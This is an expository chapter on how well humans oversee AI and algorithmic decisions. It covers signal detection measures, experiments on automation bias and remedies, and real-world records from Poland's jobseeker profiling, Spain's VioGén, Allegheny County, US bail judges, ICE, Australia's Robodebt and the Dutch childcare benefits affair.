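A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise.

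Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer objects when an output seems suspicious enough. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer objects at a given level of suspicion.

The usual formulas assume that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, of the same width, for wrong ones. Let H be the detection rate and F the false override rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.3. Then:

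- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily.

The table applies these formulas to the two offices in the earlier example, which had the same override rate. It adds a third case, in which the first office tells its reviewers to be more suspicious but does not help them recognise errors.

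| Office | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs changed, of 950 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 20 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| First office, told to be more suspicious | 33 | 140 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Second office | 45 | 15 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

After the instruction, the first office catches 13 more errors and wrongly changes 100 more correct outputs. A manager who saw only the detection rate would think review had improved a great deal.

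More objections from reviewers are sometimes worth the extra false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that in pill dispensing, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could give a patient the wrong medicine. The difference is smaller in benefits decisions, because wrongly overriding the AI can also leave someone without money. The right balance also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

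It is harder to test whether reviewers catch unfairness, because somebody first has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI picks three of the women and four of the men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which might breach a standard set by the supplier, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which takes this example from Langer and colleagues, asks whether an overseer at the organisation using the system would be bound by the supplier's standard. Until someone settles that, two careful overseers could disagree about whether the AI's selection was an error.

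### Experiments up to 2023

Before surveying oversight policies, Green ran an influential experiment on risk scores with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, published in 2019. They asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Even people who saw an algorithm's risk score made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been. Seeing the score led people to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. But the participants weren't judges. And because risk scores don't give a clear right answer in each case, the experiment measured average accuracy rather than how often people caught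 errors.

In work published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. In their first study, participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This is a narrow sense of the term, because people who follow an algorithm and an expert equally may still follow both when they are wrong.

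The second study varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It is a serious problem for oversight because reviewers are least likely to object when the AI's prediction matches their own prejudice.

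Their third study repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and the stereotype effect didn't appear. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert. One study can't show how long such alertness lasts. Another Dutch experiment, by Friso Selten and colleagues, found that police officers tended to follow AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Such officers could correct AI mistakes they recognise, but they would be less likely to catch mistakes they would make themselves.

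*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper combined different kinds of result using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between set options, which is what most reviewers of government AI do. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, there was an average gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

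The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, and the two together were 90 per cent accurate.

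Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an official is most useful as a reviewer when they know something the AI doesn't, such as what a claimant said on the phone. This is only a hypothesis, and the results varied a lot between experiments for reasons the analysis only partly explained. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or quality, so they provide little evidence about other reasons for involving a person, such as giving a claimant somebody to argue with.

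### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

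The applicants were 528 real people who had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

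The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, than the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They had enough information to spot the problem, including a warning and a display of how the AI had graded each characteristic, but this information made no measurable difference.

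The professionals often went against the AI. Even when it graded the first applicant two points above the second, they chose the first only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, but on average they earned no more than people without an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to the algorithm rather than biased towards it. In signal detection terms, they were ready to object but poor at telling when they should. Their many overrides would have looked like independent judgement to an agency that counted them.

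Interviews with 13 participants help to explain this. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The study supports the first claim well, but the second is harder to judge because the experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone.

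### Doctors with a language model

Newer experiments use language models, which can give a wrong answer along with fluent reasons and references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. For each of 16 questions, the doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

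The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The doctors were also probably less accurate than CORA alone. On 192 questions that three doctors rated, the published figures imply that CORA alone was right on almost 88 per cent.

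Within that average, doctors responded very differently to wrong advice when its citations seemed to support it. Among cases where CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the citations, so a doctor who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, careful reviewers could plausibly fail this way, since the doctors did look at the sources and often seemed to be persuaded by them.

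There is less evidence from benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the US, describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Caseworkers can't take that accuracy for granted when a question is unfamiliar.

### Testing the remedies

People might be swayed less by an AI's answer if they had to commit to their own before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. As a group, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the advice and an explanation straight away, although people liked them less. This is fairly good evidence that slowing people down helps them catch errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. CORA's users all answered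 first, yet many still gave up a correct answer when the sources seemed to favour a wrong one.

*Explanations* have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people used a language model's answers to difficult questions, with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they reduced objections without helping people tell the two apart. People relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. This seems to conflict with the CORA result, but both results make sense if sources help when they expose a mistake and mislead when they appear to support it.

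The AI can also present evidence without recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares recommendations with this "hypothesis-driven" design. Two designs can produce equal accuracy but differ in how they affect the amount of evidence people want before they decide. The hypothesis-driven design left that amount close to what it was without AI. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when a language model was wrong, but no better overall. They may have caught more errors partly by doubting more of the correct answers.

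*Uncertainty displays* tell reviewers how confident the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from these either, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes their benefits as inconsistent. A more promising version gives the reviewer a short list of answers with a known probability of containing the right one. The reviewer chooses from the list unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. Sterz and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on certain tasks, but a reviewer limited to the list can't correct the AI when the right answer isn't on it.

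*Warnings* have produced one of the clearer improvements. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to judge whether 60 images of tissue samples showed an invented disease, using a simple rule based on which colour of cell was more common. An AI gave advice on each image and was wrong about all ten samples with a particular mix of colours. The researchers told some students that 20 per cent of the advice was wrong, told others that 80 per cent was correct, and gave the rest no figure.

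When the AI was wrong, students told it was "20 per cent wrong" made errors on 13 per cent of samples, compared with 20 per cent for those told it was "80 per cent correct" and 29 per cent for those given no information. The groups did equally well when the AI was right, so the warning helped students catch errors without making them reject good advice. The only clear difference was between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group given no information. It appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, as students without a warning came to follow the AI more often.

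The students who got no warning later estimated that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time, which was close to the truth. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed some of them. A more general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, students with AI and a warning still made more errors than students without AI. The warnings were about the AI's mistakes rather than people's own automation bias, so the experiments don't directly test the awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The errors were also easy to see and all of one kind, so a warning was more likely to help than it would be with a file that is missing a letter.

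The results for *training on known errors* are less consistent. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early on became less likely to follow it, but other research suggests that such people may become too reluctant to use it. Their objections would then increase more than the number of errors they catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference. Sterz and colleagues also describe the effects of training as inconsistent. A course that teaches officials to recognise a particular system's typical mistakes might work better than general exposure to failure, but these results don't establish that.

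Evidence on a second reviewer is more indirect. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, which supports the EDPS's preference for reviewers who don't see each other's answers. But the procedure also adds a person, so the improvement may not come from independence alone, and it can't catch errors that the first person and the AI both make. The result also gives little support to the more common arrangement, in which a supervisor countersigns a decision after seeing both the AI's output and the caseworker's view.

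Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the right value to flag an error. An agency that asks officials to justify every override, but not every acceptance, may therefore be discouraging the corrections it wants. Paying a bonus made no meaningful difference. People's attitude to AI predicted their performance best. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so their advantage didn't come only from objecting more often.

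### Do these results apply to real officials?

A common criticism of this research is that its participants are the wrong people. Someone classifying invented tissue samples for course credit or a small fee has no training, no responsibility for a patient and no colleague to ask. An experienced caseworker might do much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives this criticism some support. It compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public of similar age and education on a hypothetical military targeting task. The researchers think the cadets' training, which includes making decisions with AI, made them more likely to use AI appropriately, though they say they can't prove it.

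Defenders of the experiments reply that professionals make similar mistakes, as the radiologists in the EDPS's example did. CORA's users were doctors, and the Joint Research Centre's participants chose applicants or assessed borrowers in their own fields. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but they compared results across very different experiments and did not test the difference directly.

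Professionals have also caught errors. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study of US child welfare screeners who worked with a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite other cases in which operators found a system's mistakes. Expertise can make reviewers less likely to miss errors, but it doesn't seem to remove the problem. It probably helps most when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, such as what a caller has just told a screener.

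The setting is a bigger problem than the participants. In an experiment, people can reject any advice without asking a manager, and researchers often pay them for being right. Officials may need permission to disagree, or may have a target for closing cases. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets gradually lead reviewers to accept advice routinely instead of scrutinizing it, a change that an hour-long experiment can't measure.

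Experiments also tend to show participants the relevant evidence. Vicente and Matute's students could see the tissue sample beside the AI's label, whereas a benefits official may have to search an 80-page file for the one letter that shows the recommendation is wrong. A high detection rate in an experiment may therefore be weak evidence that officials have time to look for such errors.

Finally, researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, and this can determine whether review helps. In Vicente and Matute's task, one recommendation in six was wrong. Suppose reviewers like those in the first office catch 40 per cent of errors and wrongly change about 4 per cent of correct outputs. If one output in six is wrong, they would fix about 67 of every 1,000 outputs and spoil about 35. If the AI in their own office is wrong only once in 100 cases, they would fix 4 of every 1,000 and spoil about 42.

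## Operating records: how often officials depart from the AI

Researchers studying a working office can't control how often the AI is wrong, as they can in an experiment. Their main evidence is the log that the software keeps.

A full record of a case includes the AI's recommendation, the official's final decision, how long the official had the case open, the reason for any change, and who the official was. The recommendation and the decision are enough to calculate an override rate. The times show whether the official could have read the file, and the reasons may show that the official had information the system lacked. The officials' identities matter because an override rate of 5 per cent could mean that everyone changes one case in 20, or that a few people change many cases and their colleagues change none.

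Researchers can learn more by linking these records to later events, such as whether a released defendant missed a court date. They also look for natural experiments, in which an accident or a new rule changes the recommendations or makes it easier or harder for officials to disagree with them, while the rest of the job stays much the same.

### Poland: six changes in every 1,000 cases

Between 2014 and 2019, every public job centre in Poland used the jobseeker algorithm described earlier, which sorted people into three categories called "profiles". As the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions from registration data, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and the software added them up. A higher total supposedly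 meant that the person was harder to employ. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and one above 59 in the third.

The third profile had the most serious consequences. People in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, but in practice they lost access to most training and job programmes. This may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

Formally, counsellors had to approve every profile, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of them, according to 2015 ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. At that rate, a counsellor who profiled an average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two profiles. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to disagree but rarely did.

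The low override rate is hard to read as a sign that staff trusted the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. An office can dislike a tool that is usually correct, so overrides may still have been rare because the profiles were nearly always right.

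Lack of time is a more convincing explanation. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. That left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and some counsellors probably skipped questions.

Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing, because counsellors were supposed to type a justification only if they changed the profile. If that took three minutes, it would have lengthened a five-minute interview by more than half. The software displayed a reminder that it registered every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

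The record also misses some of the disagreement. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why a person might find it difficult to take up work, but homelessness wasn't among them. Some counsellors ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", or made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe these as ways of working around the system without openly correcting it.

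A counsellor who adjusts the answers until the profile looks right has overruled the computer, but the log shows agreement and the supervisor has no written explanation to check. The unemployed person couldn't check the answers either, because counsellors were told to hide the answer choices, and couldn't appeal against the profile. The rule that made it harder to disagree openly may therefore have led some counsellors to disagree in a way nobody could review.

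*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology as influences on whether staff oversee an algorithm. Explanations that rely only on automation bias are therefore incomplete. A counsellor with no such bias may still accept a bad profile if changing it takes time and attracts attention.

The log could not show how many profiles were wrong, because it contained no independent judgement. To find out, the ministry could have asked second counsellors to interview a sample of people without seeing the first result. It can no longer run that test on the working system, because the government withdrew the system in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

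### Spain: police keep 95 per cent of scores

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since July 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form, VioGén calculates a risk level, and each level requires certain protective measures. Under the current protocol, the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the system. VioGén doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-off points stay fixed as it runs. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) nevertheless describes it as likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act.

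By January 2025, police had made over 7.1 million VioGén assessments of more than 831,500 women, a much larger scale than in any experiment. The system is still in use. Spain introduced a new version in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and the Interior Ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) contains statistics from the system for May 2026.

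Police officers using VioGén leave its risk score unchanged about 95 per cent of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, takes this figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have stayed the same, or the officials may have been repeating the old number. If the rate had held throughout, police would still have used their own judgement to change about 355,000 assessments.

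The rules on which changes officers can make also matter. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a power to raise the score. If officers can only raise it, those who think a score is too high cannot correct it, so the other 5 per cent would contain only cases that officers thought the system had underestimated. The 2025 protocol says more broadly that officers can modify the result.

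Some of the scores that officers saw were too low. About 8 per cent of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. These are serious failures, but a detection rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how many dangerous cases officers recognised and moved to a higher level.

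The share of killings also depends on how many women receive each rating. Suppose the system rates 900 women as low risk and 100 as high risk, and 1 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second are attacked again. Nine of the 14 attacks would be on women rated low risk, even though the system correctly identified which group was in more danger.

Police protection makes the outcomes harder to interpret. If an officer raises a woman's rating, police might check on her every day, and the man might stay away because of those checks. Her record would then show a high rating and no further violence, just as it would if the officer had been wrong to raise it.

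Override rates are also hard to compare over time. In 2025 the ministry abolished the lowest of its five levels, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women at that level had gone on to suffer serious attacks. With four levels, officers have fewer ways to disagree, so the override rate could change even if their judgement didn't. Officers also repeat the initial form as often as necessary until the file goes to court. If new information changes an answer, the level can change without an override.

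The Interior Ministry is best placed to judge the overrides because it has the scores, the officers' decisions and later police reports. Eticas offered it a free, confidential audit, which never took place, and then carried out an external audit without access to the system's data. In a news report archived by Alliance for HOPE, Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of gender violence research, rejected the findings because Eticas didn't have that data. He was also wary of an outside audit because it might endanger the women on record.

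Both concerns are reasonable, but they justify keeping an inspection confidential, not forgoing one. Most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it, according to Eticas. An independent inspector could compare women whose ratings officers raised with similar women whose ratings were left alone, and read the case notes to see what the officers knew.

### Rival explanations for a low override rate

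The Polish and Spanish figures are compatible with several explanations, which can all be partly true at once. Each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | Independent reviewers reach the same decisions | A second judgement by people who haven't seen the output |
| Officials defer to it | They decide differently when they can't see the output | Similar cases with the output hidden |
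| Officials lack time | They override more when they have fewer cases | Caseloads and time per case, by office and week |
| Disagreeing is costly | They override more when the rule becomes easier | Rates before and after the change, compared with offices where nothing changed |

In Poland there is good evidence that officials lacked time and that disagreeing with the AI was burdensome, but not enough to say how much each contributed. The causes in Spain are less clear. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload increases. The ministry could test this by comparing busy and quiet weeks in the same police unit.

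More time is not proof of better review, because officers with spare time might change more scores and still choose the wrong ones to change. The third and fourth tests show why the override rate is low, while the first shows whether a low rate is a problem.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

The child welfare screeners mentioned earlier worked in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Screeners there take calls about possible abuse or neglect, and since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, investigation was the default, and a screener who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

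For that study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the faulty scores should have been and compared them with the scores shown on screen. The screeners were less willing to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when departing from a score required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike the Polish and Spanish figures, this study had a corrected score to compare with each wrong one, so the researchers could check whether staff disagreed with the tool when its score was wrong. But the corrected score is still only a prediction. The study shows that screeners could often sense a fault in the software. It provides less evidence about cases in which the tool worked as designed and was wrong about the family.

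The screeners had heard allegations that the tool didn't take into account. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they departed from its scores about a third of the time. Poland's counsellors departed from their tool's results about one time in 170. Requiring a supervisor's consent doesn't necessarily stop staff from disagreeing with a tool, at least where they have information of their own to give the supervisor.

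In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of a county's decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9 with staff making the decisions. This is evidence that overrides can make a system's results more equal. To judge whether they also made the results better, researchers would need to know which children were in danger in the families that weren't investigated. The county can identify some of them, for example from later calls, but it can't see harm that nobody reports.

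### Judges who override often

US judges often receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They are used to relying on their own judgement and, unlike a counsellor in a Polish job centre, have little reason to fear a supervisor. They are therefore likely to disagree with the score often, and would be among the best overseers if frequent disagreement were a sign of good oversight.

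In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

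An average for the whole court would hide this difference. It would also mislead managers, because pushing judges to override more would mostly add bad overrides, while banning overrides would remove the good ones. A court would do better to find out what its most accurate judges look at.

Override rates can also differ between groups. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override this default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An override rate alone wouldn't show whether human discretion narrowed a racial gap, as it did in Allegheny County, or worked against Black defendants, as it did in Kentucky.

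Kentucky also shows why a single year of data can mislead. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the new law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation of only the first few months would have overestimated the law's effect.

Results can be uneven even when every override is correct. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 claims from people who write fluent letters, and 100 of 1,000 from people who don't. An official opens the full file for 80 of the wrong refusals in the first group but only 20 in the second, because the fluent letters make the problem obvious. If the official corrects every error in the files they open, the override rate is 5 per cent and every override is right. But 80 people in the second group have lost money they were owed,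 compared with 20 in the first. To detect this, an agency would have to record how much effort officials spend on each group as well as how often they change the result.

### When the agency changes the recommendation

Agencies can also change what counts as disagreement. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone. The tool weighs the risk that the person will flee or endanger the public. It originally recommended either detention or release, but Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. Officers could still override the tool.

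In the New York area, ICE released about 47 per cent of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019, according to records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained. An officer could release a low-risk person in 2016 by following the tool, but had to depart from it to do so in 2018.

The change in the tool probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the Trump administration was also pressing for more detention. If ICE had changed the tool in some offices before others, researchers could have separated the two effects. ICE's records of what officers recommended and supervisors approved would help to show where the releases stopped. Even without that evidence, officers' near-total agreement with the tool shouldn't be taken as a sign that it assessed people well, because it gave the same advice about people at low and high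 risk.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Operating records can reveal large differences between offices, or a sudden change after a new rule, but they rarely contain the right answer.

Later events fill only part of this gap. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases them. A researcher who studied only released defendants would therefore miss the cases in which judges may have been too strict. This is called the *selective labels* problem.

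Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Judges therefore receive similar defendants, but some release many more of them. The outcomes of defendants released by a lenient judge help researchers estimate what would have happened if a stricter judge had released similar people instead of detaining them. This method depends on near-random assignment and on judges who differ enough in how strict they are. A benefits office that sends its hardest claims to its most experienced staff couldn't use the same comparison without further adjustments.

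Benefits offices also discover only some of their mistakes. They may discover a wrong refusal if the claimant appeals, or a wrong payment if an investigator later checks it. But if an official approves the AI's wrong refusal and the claimant never appeals, the log will show that the official agreed with the AI, and the mistake will go uncorrected.

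## What audits, inquiries and court cases found

Auditors, inquiries and courts can often find information that is missing from an agency's logs, because the law gives them access. Depending on their powers, they can demand internal emails, question staff under oath, inspect the software or reopen individual cases.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into an unlawful debt-collection programme, shows how much evidence an inquiry can obtain when it has the power to demand it. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it issued 200 notices for information and 180 for documents, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents. The Commission also heard 115 witnesses. Eticas, by contrast, had to audit Spain's VioGén without the police's data.

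### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS) used Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. DHS compared the earnings people had reported to it with what their employers had reported to the tax office.

DHS had made this comparison for years, but officials used to investigate before they raised a debt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the old process. Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They contacted the person and asked for payslips. If the payslips didn't arrive, they used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer.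 Officers could estimate fortnightly income from an annual total only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

That restriction mattered because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaged over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, her earnings come to $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have had undeclared income while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

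DHS removed the old check in two stages. From July 2015, officers handled 100,000 cases under new rules. They still calculated debts by hand but no longer asked employers for records, and they averaged the annual figure if a person didn't reply or left gaps. From September 2016, software did the averaging, and DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week.

This left the people accused of owing money to find the mistakes. DHS expected them to go online and correct figures that could be five years old, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. Only about 40 per cent of people in a 2015 pilot had made contact, so DHS had good reason to expect that most people would not correct their figures. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of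 those who had gone through the online system.

Staff who heard from people often couldn't help them. Glenn found that service centre staff didn't always know how the system worked. He was also initially concerned that too few cases qualified for a compliance officer to step in. A Senate committee report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022) describes the case of a woman with a brain injury. Debt recovery should have stopped during her appeal, and officials had noted this on her record, but they couldn't override the automated process.

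Glenn's own investigation was another missed chance. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department first gave the Ombudsman only a later, more favourable opinion. When pressed, it handed over the warning with an explanation that the Commission found untrue. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". The software followed its rules, but an average alone could not establish a debt. Ministers later cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

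The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that this method couldn't establish a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

Reform has been slower. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and a legal duty for public servants to assist the Ombudsman. Three years later, in July 2026, the government asked the Attorney-General to develop such a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

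### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

Robodebt applied fixed rules and was not AI in the sense of machine learning. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied it for the Commission, called it a "relatively basic" automated system that couldn't learn from mistakes (The New Daily, 2023).

The Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The 2015 stage did have a human in the loop, because officers calculated the debts themselves, but they still had to use averages. The old process protected people because an officer could get the payroll records and had to try to do so before raising a debt.

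This lesson applies to machine learning too, since an official who can't get the evidence can't correct a wrong output, whatever kind of software produced it. Robodebt offers much less evidence about automation bias, because its main error was a bad rule applied to everyone, which lawyers could spot without reading individual case files. A machine-learning model can make different mistakes in different cases, and a reviewer may have to find them one by one.

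### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model to help choose which applications staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed each high-scoring application by hand, but had no information about why the model had given it a high score.

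The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a factor. An official could find a mistake in a family's paperwork but couldn't see that nationality had helped to put that family under investigation.

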